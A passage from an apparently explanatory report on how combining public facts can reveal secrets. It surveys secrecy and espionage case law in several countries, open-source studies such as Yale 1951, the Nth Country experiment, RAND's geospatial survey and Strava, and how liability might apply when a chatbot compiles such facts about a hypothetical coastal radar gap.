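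In the detainee case, the argument for withholding even names that seemed trivial was that an expert might see their significance. The plaintiffs argued that terrorists probably knew the names already, but were told that a full list would remove the terrorists' doubts. They also pointed out that the government had itself released some names, and the answer was that the rest would complete the picture. Each answer is plausible, but together they leave the plaintiffs with hardly any fact that could defeat the claim.

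Jameel Jaffer, who litigated secrecy cases for the American Civil Liberties Union, criticized the theory in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) for encouraging judges to defer to intelligence agencies. If only someone with all the pieces of information can judge the importance of one piece, a judge who has seen a few has little basis for disagreeing with an agency that says it has seen the rest.

The government replies that Congress wrote the law this way, and the D.C. Circuit largely agreed. The exemption for law enforcement records applies when harm "could reasonably be expected", which calls for a prediction, and counterterrorism officials are better placed than judges to make one. Waiting for proof could mean waiting until the harm occurs, and nobody can take back a list after its release. An adversary might also learn from a full public explanation which pieces it still lacks.

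The example of the two xor digits shows that the government can be right in principle, since one meaningless digit can complete a secret. It also suggests that a strong claim would identify the secret and the other piece, and explain how they combine. An agency could give this information to a judge in private, as the Secretary of Defense gave a classified explanation in *Halkin*. If the agency can name neither the secret nor any other piece, its argument would apply equally well to almost any record it holds.

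### Untested predictions

These rulings are weak evidence of how dangerous compilations are. The courts mostly accepted officials' predictions, and they didn't require proof that an adversary had put such pieces together or ask anyone to try. *Halkin* may have rested on stronger evidence than outsiders can see, because part of the evidence was classified. One of the declarations in the detainee case had already come before the Third Circuit in a dispute over closed hearings. The Third Circuit called it "to some degree speculative" but deferred to it, and the D.C. Circuit followed that approach.

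Officials can also be wrong about facts that are easier to check. The D.C. Circuit's opinion states that every detainee had access to lawyers, the courts and the press. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2003) reported that, after the court heard the case, the Justice Department's inspector general had raised serious questions about those claims. His doubts don't show that officials were wrong about what terrorists would do with the full list. That prediction was never tested, because the government won and the list stayed secret.

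The prediction in *Sims* would have been easier to test, because the CIA could have given the institutions' names to a few specialists with security clearances and counted how many of the researchers they identified correctly.

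## Prosecutions of people who compiled public facts

Withholding rules govern what agencies release, but a private person who compiles public facts has to worry about whether doing so is a crime. American judges overturned an espionage conviction based on public sources, while Norwegian judges convicted two researchers over a study of intelligence stations.

### What counts as defense information

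The main American law is the Espionage Act of 1917, which makes it a crime to pass information "relating to the national defense" to a foreign country with intent, or reason to believe, that it will be used to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation.

The material in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gorin v. United States* (1941) came from naval intelligence files, not public sources. Gorin, a Soviet citizen, had paid Salich, a civilian investigator for naval intelligence in California, for the contents of more than fifty reports. Most described the movements of Japanese officials and private citizens on the West Coast. The two men argued that the reports were innocuous and that the Espionage Act should cover only the places and things it listed, such as ships and forts. They warned that a wider reading would let a jury convict someone for sending a published crop report abroad.

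The Court upheld both convictions, with sentences of six years for Gorin and four for Salich. It read "national defense" to include the armed forces and "related activities of national preparedness", and left juries to decide whether a particular document was connected with them. In the Court's view, the intent requirement limited the law sufficiently because the accused must have acted in bad faith. The Court added that a person who passes on a report published by Congress or the military will in all likelihood have no such intent. It did not discuss facts that the government had neither published nor tried to hide.

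### Heine's reports on the aircraft industry

Four years later a lower court decided a case about exactly that kind of facts. Heine, a German-born American who had managed car plants for Ford, returned to the United States in May 1940. Volkswagen had asked him to learn what he could about the American car and aviation industries. He read magazines, newspapers and technical catalogs, wrote to aircraft makers, talked to one or two factory employees, and visited exhibits at the New York World's Fair. His reports condensed what he learned into an overview of which aircraft the country was making, how many, where, and with how many workers. He mailed them to addresses in New York and Lima for forwarding to Germany, and a jury could conclude that he did so to escape detection.

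In *United States v. Heine* (1945), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned Heine's conviction for conspiring to break the Espionage Act. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion, accepted that Heine was collecting information so that Germany would know about American defenses if war came. But the act also covers help to friendly countries, so any reading that made Heine's reports criminal would make it equally criminal to send them to an ally. If every fact useful in war related to the national defense, a person could go to prison for sending a railway map to a British subject. Hand did not believe Congress had intended this.

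Hand then considered what the armed services had tried to keep secret. Under *Gorin*, people could repeat what the services had published. Hand saw no rational difference between a fact in an official report and one that the services had never thought it necessary to withhold. Nobody in authority had asked the aircraft makers to keep quiet, so anyone could lawfully publish these facts in the United States, and anything a person could publish at home could also be sent abroad. Heine had misled some of his correspondents about why he was asking, but Hand held that this did not make it a crime to pass on the information.

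The prosecution could still point out that Heine had sifted and arranged the material. Hand answered that the statute was aimed at the substance of forbidden information, "not at the act of making it more readily available for use". It was therefore legally irrelevant that Heine had saved his readers effort. In the 1989 rap sheet case, by contrast, the Supreme Court treated the effort of finding scattered records as a form of protection.

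The court still upheld Heine's conviction for conspiring to act as a foreign agent without registering, for which he had already served his sentence. Because Volkswagen had never made aircraft, the judges thought it obvious that he was working for the German state.

Heine mostly gathered information, and Hand did not identify any fact that emerged only from combining it and that the services wanted to hide. At Marrowick, nobody has tried to hide the five items, but the military would probably want to hide the weekend gap in its radar coverage. A defense lawyer would argue from *Heine* that all the substance was public and the compiler only arranged it. A prosecutor would reply that the gap is itself substance and that nobody had published it. *Heine* does not settle that argument. The Second Circuit later described its ruling narrowly in *United States v. Rosenberg*, as covering information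 that the armed forces had consented to make public.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979, the government made much the same argument as that prosecutor when it sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote the article and said he had used only unclassified sources. The magazine had sent the Department of Energy a copy to check the technical details. Officials answered that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them, but the magazine refused.

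In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication while the case was pending. The government claimed it could censor even public information if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", the information threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

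Warren also found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, so he did not have to rely on that claim alone. He still gave weight to what Morland had done with the public information, which required recognizing what was relevant and asking the right questions or guessing correctly. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin also found that published work suggested several possible designs but nowhere correctly described the type that the United States used. On that view, a writer who picks the right design gives readers something new even if every candidate is already in print.

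Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb without a large industrial base, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and finish sooner. Today this would be called a claim about uplift. It was based on sworn statements from experts who disagreed. Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided it would only produce more opinions.

The law required the defendants to have "reason to believe" that the data would be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, but not to want this. Morland and his editors wanted to inform public debate about nuclear weapons. Warren called that aim laudable, but he found that they had reason to believe the harm would follow. Energy officials had already warned the editors of this harm, by telephone and then in person.

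The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts how the case collapsed. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in his own letter, which another newspaper published. The government dropped the case, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979. According to Physics Today, Allan Adler of the American Civil Liberties Union said the department withdrew after its own officials told a Senate subcommittee that the information was on open library shelves at two weapons laboratories.

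If Adler was right, Warren was probably wrong about how much was secret. Warren had read a statement from the physicist Hans Bethe, who did not believe that anyone outside the government's weapons programs knew the concepts. An expert may know a subject thoroughly without knowing what libraries hold on it, so a legal test that depends on what is "public" can give the wrong result when the sources are scattered. The encyclopedia describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, but it is a weak one because it was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, and the government abandoned the case before any higher court decided whether he was right.

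### The Norwegian study of intelligence stations

In 1979, Nils Petter Gleditsch, a Norwegian, and Owen Wilkes, a New Zealander, both researchers at the Peace Research Institute in Oslo, published a report on US-funded electronic intelligence gathering in Norway. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Norway nets its own spies*, the Norwegian government had financed their research, and the stations they described collected data on Soviet military activity. Prosecutors charged the two men with breaking national security law, but not with the more serious offense of spying for a foreign power. Gleditsch said the Russians had long known about the stations and that only the Norwegian people had not.

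The Oslo City Court tried the two men in May 1981, and the Supreme Court heard the case in February 1982. They lost, and both received a fine and a suspended prison sentence, as Gleditsch (2015) recalls in *Surveillance Under Control?*

Norwegian law at the time punished anyone who unlawfully caused, or helped to cause, the disclosure of something that ought to stay secret for national security. Straffelovkommisjonen's *Rikets sikkerhet* (2003), an official review of Norway's security offenses, explains that a "secret" could include a set of facts from open sources, if someone had combined them in a way that gave insight into an otherwise secret matter. Norway's Supreme Court did not think the constitution's free speech clause prevented it from convicting people who published such a compilation, even though no single fact in it was secret.

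Under the Norwegian rule, arranging public facts could create a secret, whereas Hand treated the arrangement of the facts in Heine's reports as irrelevant and asked whether the services had tried to suppress the facts themselves. Norwegian prosecutors also did not have to show that the researchers wanted to help a foreign state.

The rule had limits. Straffelovkommisjonen cites a 1980 judgment under which the matter must be so little known beforehand that it counts as a secret, and its disclosure must damage national security. The information must also be correct, although the statute did not say so. But a companion offense covered people who merely acquired secrets, on the reasoning that it would be too late to intervene once they were disclosed. In principle, a researcher could therefore have broken the law by completing a compilation, before showing it to anyone.

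The convictions are poor evidence of how much the report helped an adversary. If Gleditsch was right that the Soviet Union already knew about the stations, publishing the report added little military risk and mainly informed Norwegians.

Norway also had a separate offense for collecting political or personal information, such as facts about refugees, for a foreign state. In a 2014 judgment, the Norwegian Supreme Court held that the collector must work secretly or use unlawful means, but may take the facts from open sources. As with Heine's failure to register, the crime is working covertly for a foreign state, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the compiler discovered a secret.

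### Germany's mosaic theory

German courts applied a similar idea to the Norwegian one, under the name "mosaic theory". A person could betray a state secret by combining public facts, if together they revealed something new that the state needed to hide from foreign powers. Prosecutors could therefore treat the combination itself as the secret, whereas the American theory of the same name lets an agency withhold a single fact.

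The theory became controversial after October 1962, when the magazine *Der Spiegel* published a critical report on West Germany's readiness for war. Police occupied its offices, and the authorities jailed its publisher, Rudolf Augstein, and several colleagues on suspicion of treason. The magazine's defenders argued that much of the material had already appeared elsewhere. In 1965 the Federal Court of Justice refused, for lack of evidence, to open a trial against Augstein or Conrad Ahlers, the article's main author, so no trial court decided whether the article had illegally compiled public facts. The publishing company also challenged the search of its offices, but the challenge failed when the Federal Constitutional Court's eight judges split evenly in the *Spiegel-decision* (1966).

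Parliament then rewrote the law, working from two bills, one from the Social Democrats and one from the government. *Schriftlicher Bericht des Sonderausschusses für die Strafrechtsreform*, by Arndt, Diemer-Nicolaus and colleagues, examined the bills together. The Social Democrats complained that courts had sometimes read the old offenses very broadly, and pointed to the debate about treason by the press that the *Spiegel* affair had started.

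Since 1968, German law has defined a state secret as a fact, object or piece of knowledge that only a limited group of people can access, and that the state must hide from foreign powers to avert a danger of serious harm to its external security. A fact that anyone can look up does not meet the first condition, and lawyers generally think this ended the mosaic theory in its old form. The word "knowledge" is still open to some argument, because a conclusion only one researcher has drawn is, in a sense, accessible only to a limited group.

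The reform also distinguished journalists from spies. Someone who publishes a state secret without aiming to harm Germany or help a foreign power commits an offense only if an official body was keeping it secret and publication creates the danger of serious harm. But a person who gathers information against Germany for a foreign intelligence service can be guilty even if none of it is secret.

### China's rule for linked data, and a Russian case

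China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, explicitly requires secrecy authorities to guard against leaks that arise when data are aggregated or linked. It also requires state bodies and other organizations to strengthen their protection of data that become state secrets when combined.

These duties fall on organizations that hold data. A ministry with two harmless data sets has to consider what they would reveal together before joining them. The provision does not set a punishment or an intent requirement for an outsider who links public records, so it does not settle the question Heine's judges faced. Such a person may still be at risk under other laws. Since 2023, China's espionage law has covered documents and data that concern national security and interests, as well as formal state secrets.

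People who compile public facts without knowing which conclusions are forbidden risk prosecution, as the Russian case of Igor Sutyagin shows. Sutyagin was a researcher without a security clearance who wrote reports on nuclear arms and arms control, mostly for the Russian press. Bellona, an environmental organization, reported that the charges against him rested on a secret decree and that investigators were not troubled that the disputed information was available in open sources. In 2004 a Moscow court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

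The table shows how these laws might apply to someone who worked out the Marrowick conclusion alone, if the radars belonged to the country in question.

| Law | Publishes the conclusion | Secretly sends it to a foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| United States, following *Heine* | Probably lawful, unless the conclusion counts as new defense information | The same, but acting as an unregistered foreign agent is a crime |
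| Norway, as the law stood in 1982 | Could be a crime if the conclusion is correct, little known and damaging | Could be a more serious crime |
| West Germany before 1968 | Could be a crime under the mosaic theory | Could be a crime under the mosaic theory |
| Germany since 1968 | Probably lawful | A crime, even if nothing in it is secret |
| China | Outside the 2024 provision, but other laws might apply | Probably a crime under the espionage law |

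### Who compiles when a model answers

Heine chose what to look for, assembled the facts and sent off the result. With a commercial chatbot, a user asks for the information, a model assembles it, and a company runs the model. None of the cases above involved this division of tasks, so how they apply to chatbots is not settled law.

Suppose a user asks when the Marrowick coast is least closely watched. The model finds the five items and answers "summer weekends." The model compiled the facts, but it is not a legal person and cannot stand trial. Any charges would have to be against the user or the company.

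A user who sends the answer to a foreign intelligence service is in much the same position as Heine. Heine also had help from a man named Aldrich, who already knew the aircraft industry, and the court treated those consultations as another lawful source. If sifting and arranging make no legal difference, it should not matter whether a person or a model did them. The user's guilt would depend on whether the weekend gap counts as new information and whether they registered as a foreign agent.

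A merely curious user who publishes sensitive information compiled by a model might well lack the guilty knowledge that a conviction requires. Warren emphasized Morland's ability to recognize what mattered, and someone with that ability can usually foresee what publication might do. If the model supplies the expertise, a user might post the answer online without understanding why anyone would want it hidden.

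The company, by contrast, probably knows nothing about the question or the radar, even though its system did nearly all the work. To convict it under the American statutes, prosecutors would have to show that it at least had reason to believe the answer would cause harm or help a foreign nation. A government warning could give it that reason, as the Energy Department's calls and meeting did for *The Progressive*, but a warning about the weekend gap would also confirm that the gap exists. The Norwegian wording, which covered people who helped to cause a disclosure, would fit a company more easily, though prosecutors would presumably still have to prove that the company understood what its model was revealing.

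A chatbot also makes it harder to tell whether the conclusion is secret. The Norwegian rule applied only to matters that were little known, and the German definition requires access to be limited to a small group. A defense lawyer could argue that an answer millions of people can get by asking meets neither condition, and the prosecutor could reply that nobody had asked before this user did. The *Progressive* case raised the same difficulty, because anyone could have read the documents on the library shelves but few people knew what they contained.

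A rule like Norway's also requires that the information be correct. Models make mistakes, and a user who receives a confident answer about the radar may have no way to check it. Only the military knows for certain, so prosecutors who brought charges would publicly confirm that the model was right.

If the user runs a downloaded model on their own computer and searches the web from there, the developer may never learn of the request. The developer would have released the weights earlier, perhaps before the planning notice existed, and would hardly have had reason to believe anything about a radar at Marrowick. The user would then be the only plausible defendant.

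## What human researchers have pieced together from public sources

Judges in these cases mostly relied on experts' predictions of what an adversary could do with public facts. Three American projects produced more direct evidence. In 1951 the CIA commissioned a group at Yale University to estimate the strength of the US armed forces from public sources. In the 1960s a government weapons laboratory asked young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. In the early 2000s the research organization RAND counted how many of the government's published maps and data sets would help someone attack a site.

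### The Yale study

In *The Yale Report*, Kent traces the first project to an argument about how to predict Soviet behavior. Kent worked in the CIA office that wrote such predictions, and its partners in the armed forces disliked speculating about an enemy's intentions. The head of the office reasoned that Soviet plans must depend partly on what Soviet leaders believed about American forces. He proposed that outsiders with no access to secrets write the estimate of those forces that Moscow might have made. This would also show how much Moscow could learn with little effort.

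William Dunham, a Yale historian, recruited 15 researchers from departments as different as classics and chemistry. A few had served in naval intelligence, and all of them knew how to use a large library. They used only unclassified printed sources. Between late June and September 1, 1951, they worked 99 person-weeks and wrote 627 pages, mostly on the organization, location and equipment of the army, navy and air force.

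Kent quickly reviewed the conclusions and told the CIA's director that the report was probably about 90% correct. President Truman soon heard about the study and told reporters that newspapers and magazines had revealed 95% of the country's "secret information". The two figures measure different things, and neither came from a systematic check.

Truman was also wrong about where the material came from. According to Kent, the Yale group relied mainly on official and semi-official releases, and much less on the press. Senior officials had already disclosed most of these facts to Congress or in publicity for the armed services, often on purpose, while more junior staff went on treating them as secret. But the group's report also identified the Navy's first unit able to deliver an atomic bomb, which the Navy still classified as secret.

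The group's estimate of the number of American atomic bombs was closer to a true compilation. One member, a physicist with no weapons experience, combined the government's published account of the wartime bomb project with scientific and newspaper articles. He estimated that the country had between 600 and 2,400 bombs, and probably about 1,500. Readers in 1951 couldn't tell whether he was right, because the few officials who knew the number would not comment.

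More than twenty years later, one of those officials told Kent that the estimate had been too high. The physicist had missed two facts, one in a Canadian government report on a spy ring and the other in American reports to Congress. With both facts and more expertise, a researcher could have used public sources to come very close to the real number, which was one of the country's most important secrets.

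### The Nth Country Experiment

By the early 1960s four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and analysts called whichever country might be next the "Nth country." According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who had never worked on nuclear weapons could design one using only unclassified material.

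According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, the laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They also had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that they could not tell from an expert's raised eyebrows that they were on the right track.

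The laboratory had planned for one year, but the experiment lasted from spring 1964 to spring 1967 and took three person-years of work. The physicists produced a design that they considered credible without a test. After their final briefing at the laboratory, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer there, told them it would have worked. Nobody built it, so this assessment rests on expert judgment.

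Asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not. The laboratory hired selectively, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had an advantage over Second World War scientists because they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Their isolation may not have been perfect. Their report lists "possible security leaks" at the laboratory and in the published literature, but government reviewers have blacked out the details.

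The physicists needed security clearances even though all their sources were public, because any weapon design they produced would be Restricted Data. Their task differed from studying a military site because physicists can test many of their ideas by calculation. A person who suspects that nobody works at the Marrowick depot on Saturdays needs another source to check this.

### RAND's survey

The Yale and Nth Country projects each tested whether one talented group could answer one large question. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials had the different problem of deciding which of thousands of published maps and data sets to take offline. *Mapping the Risks* (2004), a RAND study for the government's mapping agencies, was an attempt to make these decisions more systematic.

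The researchers spent several person-months searching more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 offices and programs that published geographic information. They chose 629 data sets that looked most likely to contain something sensitive about important sites. RAND's geographic data specialists made a first guess at which ones might help an attacker. Its targeting specialists then ranked each data set against what attackers would need to know, and the two groups looked for other sources of the same information.

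| Result | Data sets | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 629 | 100% |
| Seemed relevant at first glance | 493 | 78% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 6% |
| Useful and hard to replace from other sources | 4 | Under 1% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The fall from 493 to 36 shows that first impressions can mislead. Most of the data sets gave only a site's general location, which an attacker could find in a phone book or on a road map. Planning an assault takes detailed and recent information, and RAND found little of that in public. It also concluded that attackers would often prefer to visit a site and look for themselves.

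By the time of the survey, agencies had withdrawn 39 of the data sets from public view, including all four in the fourth row. RAND ranked none of the other 35 as highly, so most of the withdrawals probably did little to improve security. The ranking was rough, though, because the researchers could not examine two of the four data sets they considered most significant, which were password-protected.

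The title of RAND's 2004 press release, *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists*, is stronger than the study's findings support. The researchers wrote that they could not conclude whether federal data gave attackers any special benefit. They also left out new information that someone might create by combining sources, and did not rule out that an attacker could learn more from several pieces together than from each one separately.

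Because of that omission, the Marrowick bus timetable would score close to zero under RAND's method, and the planning notice would not score much higher. An official who applied the method to all five items would probably leave them all online. RAND also gave a data set a lower score when the same information was available elsewhere. That makes sense for an official deciding whether to remove one copy, since removing it would achieve little. But a fact that appears on ten websites is easier to find and check, which helps anyone who wants to combine it with others.

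Of the 36 potentially useful data sets in the survey, 13 were tools that let users compare sites, often by combining different kinds of information, which hints that combining helps. But RAND thought people could reproduce most of these tools with simple analysis of other sources, and saw no compelling evidence that attackers try to find the best possible target.

### A map of the country's cables

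RAND found that location data is rarely significant, with the important exception that a data set could be sensitive if it revealed a weak point that wasn't obvious, such as a single link that much of a power grid or telephone network depended on. Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University in Virginia, had been mapping such dependencies.

Blumenfeld (2003) reported in *The Washington Post* that Gorman had begun mapping the physical parts of the internet about five years earlier to study their economic effects. After September 2001 he turned to security. He and two colleagues, Laurie Schintler and Rajendra Kulkarni, used only public material from the internet to place the country's fiber-optic cables and industries on one map, then used mathematical methods to look for critical links.

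The map was a true compilation because each source could show where one cable or business was, but only the combined sources showed that many businesses depended on the same few cables. When Gorman and Schintler showed their work to technology executives from large financial companies, the head of the industry group that attended said the executives were amazed by how much their systems depended on one another. They had apparently learned something new about their own businesses, which is better evidence that the compilation revealed new information than a prediction about what an enemy might learn.

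The executives suggested that the researchers not leave the building with their laptop. Government officials suggested classifying the work, and an official at the Department of Homeland Security called it a "cookbook" for exploiting the country's weaknesses. Their alarm is consistent with a serious discovery, but the university did not let *The Washington Post* print the results, so outsiders can't judge how many of the weak points were real or how many the cable companies already knew about.

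### Traces left by soldiers' phones

Some compilations combine a very large number of similar records. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the fitness company Strava's world map of exercise routes showed activity on military bases. Soldiers had recorded their runs with Strava's app, and the company had combined them with other users' runs. A single run shows where one person went on one day, but many runs in the same place can show the paths that people there use regularly. These paths stand out most where few other people use the app.

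Strava had already gathered the data and published the result, so a reader only needed to look in the right place and recognize what was there. This is accumulation as the British guidance defines it, whereas Gorman's map depended on connections between different kinds of records.

Commercial location data works similarly but can reveal much more. Phone apps collect a device's position, and data brokers sell the records. *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) recounts how an American defense contractor used such data in 2016 to follow special operations troops from their home bases to a staging post in Syria. Journalists at Wired and two German news organizations later used billions of coordinates from one broker to trace the movements of people at or around 11 American military and intelligence sites in Germany. These records were for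 sale rather than free to the public, but the buyers did not need to break into anything to get them.

The same article contains some of the most direct evidence that real adversaries do this. In a letter dated April 14, 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel. A group of legislators called this the first official confirmation that anyone had targeted American forces this way in an active war zone. But the letter gave no details, and the legislators could not obtain any. The letter does not establish whether the data led to an attack, or whether the adversaries could have found the troops without it.

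GAO's investigators used a wider range of sources, including press releases and social media groups for military families, to identify service members and connect them to their units and relatives, according to SC Media's *GAO*, a news report on the audit. In one of GAO's hypothetical scenarios, an adversary predicts a naval vessel's route by combining official announcements, news, social media posts and ship positions. This would be a compilation in the full sense, since no single source gives the route.

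GAO also examined how ten parts of the Defense Department prepare for the problem. Nine did not consistently train staff about it across all the relevant areas of security, and eight had not done all the required assessments. Most concentrated on operations security, the practice of hiding clues about what forces are doing, and neglected areas such as the physical protection of personnel. The department fully accepted 11 of GAO's 12 recommendations and partly accepted the other.

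### When one source gives everything away

Other well-known cases involve much less combining of public facts than they seem to. The investigative group Bellingcat reported in *US Soldiers Expose Nuclear Weapons Secrets Via Flashcard Apps* (2021) that American soldiers guarding nuclear weapons in Europe had been using public study apps to memorize security procedures. Anyone could read their flashcards, some of which had been online since 2013. Bellingcat found cards from all six European bases that reportedly hold such weapons, and they contained details that should never have been public.

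This was a leak, because the sensitive facts were on the cards themselves and a reader did not have to infer them. Bellingcat did combine sources, but it did so to check that the cards were genuine. According to Futurism, it compared them with other reporting and with soldiers' own photographs. A better search tool could have found the cards sooner without having to reason about them.

The case is also evidence that obscurity can protect information well but unreliably. Some of the cards were public for about eight years before journalists wrote about them, but a foreign intelligence service might have found them earlier without telling anyone.

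Bellingcat's more recent investigation falls between a leak and a compilation. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026) examined four large American bases in the Middle East that Iranian missiles and drones had damaged that year. Labels on public online maps named the functions of many buildings inside the bases. Visitors' reviews and photographs, and images the US military had published, added information about how some of them were used.

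A label alone can be revealing because it shows what a building is for. The other material confirmed some labels and added detail. Experts told Bellingcat that this information could have helped Iran choose targets, but cautioned that Iran had other sources. Earlier news reports had described Russia giving Iran intelligence, including satellite images.

Iran's strikes destroyed some labeled buildings, but this is weak evidence that Iran used the labels. Headquarters and other busy buildings are more likely than storage sheds both to be labeled and to be targeted. A stronger study would compare how often Iran hit labeled and unlabeled buildings of similar importance. Even a clear difference would not show that Iran used the map, since whatever made a building well known to map users might also have made it known to Iranian intelligence.

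### How investigators reach a conclusion

These cases show that open-source investigators begin with a question that has a definite answer. The Yale group had to describe American forces as they stood on September 1, 1951, so its members knew what to include and when to stop. "Can the coast replace a failed radar on a summer weekend?" is a much better question than "What is sensitive about Marrowick?", because almost anything might count as an answer to the second.

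The investigator then considers who would have recorded the relevant facts and why. People often publish useful material for reasons unrelated to security. For example, the services released information to reassure soldiers' families and attract recruits, and the Marrowick photograph came from a charity race. Tracing each item back to whoever first recorded it helps the investigator avoid counting copies as separate sources.

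Researchers then cross-check their findings. Vandermeersch checked a map label that identified a headquarters against a photograph the military had published and a satellite image. The best check comes from a source that could have contradicted the first one. At Marrowick, a second photograph of the yard from the same race would add little evidence that the radar is normally there, but a dated one from another month, taken by someone who had never seen the first photograph, would add much more.

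Investigators then have to decide how confident they are in each part of the conclusion. Someone studying the depot might write down the following:

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor keeps a Dunlin on Quarry Road | The photograph and the job advert | High, if the photograph is recent |
| The radar will be elsewhere from June to August | The tender and the planning notice | Moderate, because the tender has no dates |
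| Nobody works at the yard on weekends | The lack of a weekend bus | Low, because staff may drive |

The conclusion about summer weekends depends on all three claims, so it can't be more certain than the third. A careful investigator would either find better evidence about weekend work or report only the first two claims. Someone in a hurry might state the conclusion as confidently as they would state what the photograph shows.

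Investigators' last step before publication is often to contact the people concerned. Bellingcat asked NATO and the US military about the flashcards, and the Defense Department and Google about the maps. A reply can correct a mistake or reveal a danger the investigator had not considered. Investigators can learn very little from silence, since officials may refuse to comment on true claims as well as false ones.

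### Deciding what to withhold

Contacting officials before publishing can also make publication safer. The flashcards that Bellingcat described disappeared from the apps after it asked for comment, so its readers could no longer look them up. This worked because the sensitive facts were all in one source that somebody could remove. If a journalist warned the military about the Marrowick depot, the military might persuade the contractor to withdraw the tender, but it would have much more trouble removing a newspaper photograph that readers had already copied.

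Michael Vatis, who had led the government's center for protecting infrastructure, told Blumenfeld that the period between exposing a weakness and repairing it is dangerous, but he doubted that obscurity was a good long-term defense. His view suggests that an investigator should consider how quickly the owner can fix the problem, since moving a national network's cables would take far longer than closing the gap at Marrowick. The military could do that in a day by paying someone to be on call at weekends, so a short delay before publication would remove most of the risk.

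Investigators also consider how much detail their readers need. Rappaport's *On the Map* describes Gorman's offer to publish his dissertation with the more sensitive material in a separate report. RAND considered its subject sensitive, so it chose two data sets of little significance for the detailed examples in its main text. A journalist could likewise report that the coast has only one reserve radar and that it will be hard to reach for part of the year, without naming Marrowick or giving dates. The public would learn about the poor planning, and a potential attacker would still have most of the work to do.

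The story's value to the public counts in favor of publishing it. European governments neither confirm nor deny that they host American nuclear weapons, and Bellingcat noted that critics say this has hampered democratic debate. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert it consulted, argued that the secrecy protects politicians from difficult questions rather than the weapons from terrorists. If he is right, withholding the whole story would have done little for security. His argument supports reporting that the cards existed and that the bases host weapons, but it is a much weaker reason to reprint a base's security procedures.

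The bases were not secret and had operated for years, which gave Vandermeersch another reason to think publication would add little risk. But an article can still bring scattered facts to a new audience.

People who discussed Gorman's research disagreed about whether such information should be public. Richard Clarke, a former White House cybersecurity official, said Gorman should get his grade and then burn the dissertation. The chairman of a power company asked why the country had allowed so much information into the public domain. But John Young, who ran a website with aerial pictures of sensitive sites, thought a ban on something was a reason to publish it.

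Gorman's university decided that he could publish only the most general parts of his research, which hurt him personally because academics need publications to find work. The university was also seeking a cooperative relationship with the Department of Homeland Security, and an official there was trying to help its research center obtain federal money. Kathleen Sullivan, the dean of Stanford Law School, observed that the government uses research funding to persuade people to stay silent when it could not constitutionally order them to. An investigator's decision to withhold something may therefore reflect funding and institutional relationships as well as a judgment about danger.

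Gorman was able to build a career without keeping silent. He and two of his professors founded a mapping company in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security became one of its main clients. He later contrasted people who wanted to hide any data that revealed a weakness with those who wanted to fix the weakness.

### The investigations nobody hears about

Published cases are a poor guide to how often compilation works, because hardly anyone writes about an investigation that found nothing. Suppose 200 people each spend a week studying a different depot, and six discover something sensitive. Newspapers might print six stories, and readers could not tell whether six people had tried or 200. Gorman's map and the flashcards prove that such discoveries are possible, but we can't estimate a success rate from them.

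The cases that reach the public may make success look too common, and they may also leave out some of the most serious examples. Intelligence services do not announce their best results, and responsible investigators withhold the findings that would do the most harm.

RAND's survey is the main counterweight because it started from a list of data sets and counted the dull ones too. It found that under 1% were both useful and hard to replace, which is good evidence against the idea that public data is full of individually dangerous items. The survey is less informative about combinations, because the 629 data sets can form 197,506 pairs and RAND did not set out to test any of them. Most pairs would surely be useless, since a river map adds little to a list of bank branches, but the survey can't show how many would matter.

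The survey is also dated, because RAND collected its data in 2002, before smartphones and most social media. Its sample had nothing like Strava's map or a broker's file of phone locations. A survey today would have to include far more material from private individuals, most of whom have never thought about military security.

A proper human baseline would start with a random sample of sites whose owners agreed to take part. Researchers of known ability would get the same question and a fixed number of hours for each site, and the owners would grade their answers privately. The trial would count failures and false conclusions as well as successes, and its results could be compared with those of people using a language model to measure how much the model helps. The Yale study came closest to this, on the single question of the nuclear stockpile's size, because an official eventually compared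 its answer with the truth.

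## What models memorize and can connect without searching

A model that can't search has only what it learned in training, whereas the Yale researchers had a library. To help someone compile facts about a site, the model must have stored those facts and be able to produce them when asked and connect them. Researchers have tested all three abilities, mostly with novels, encyclopedia articles and invented people.

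### Repeating a text and knowing a fact

Memorization covers both the ability to repeat a passage word for word and the ability to give a fact in answer to a question, whatever the wording.

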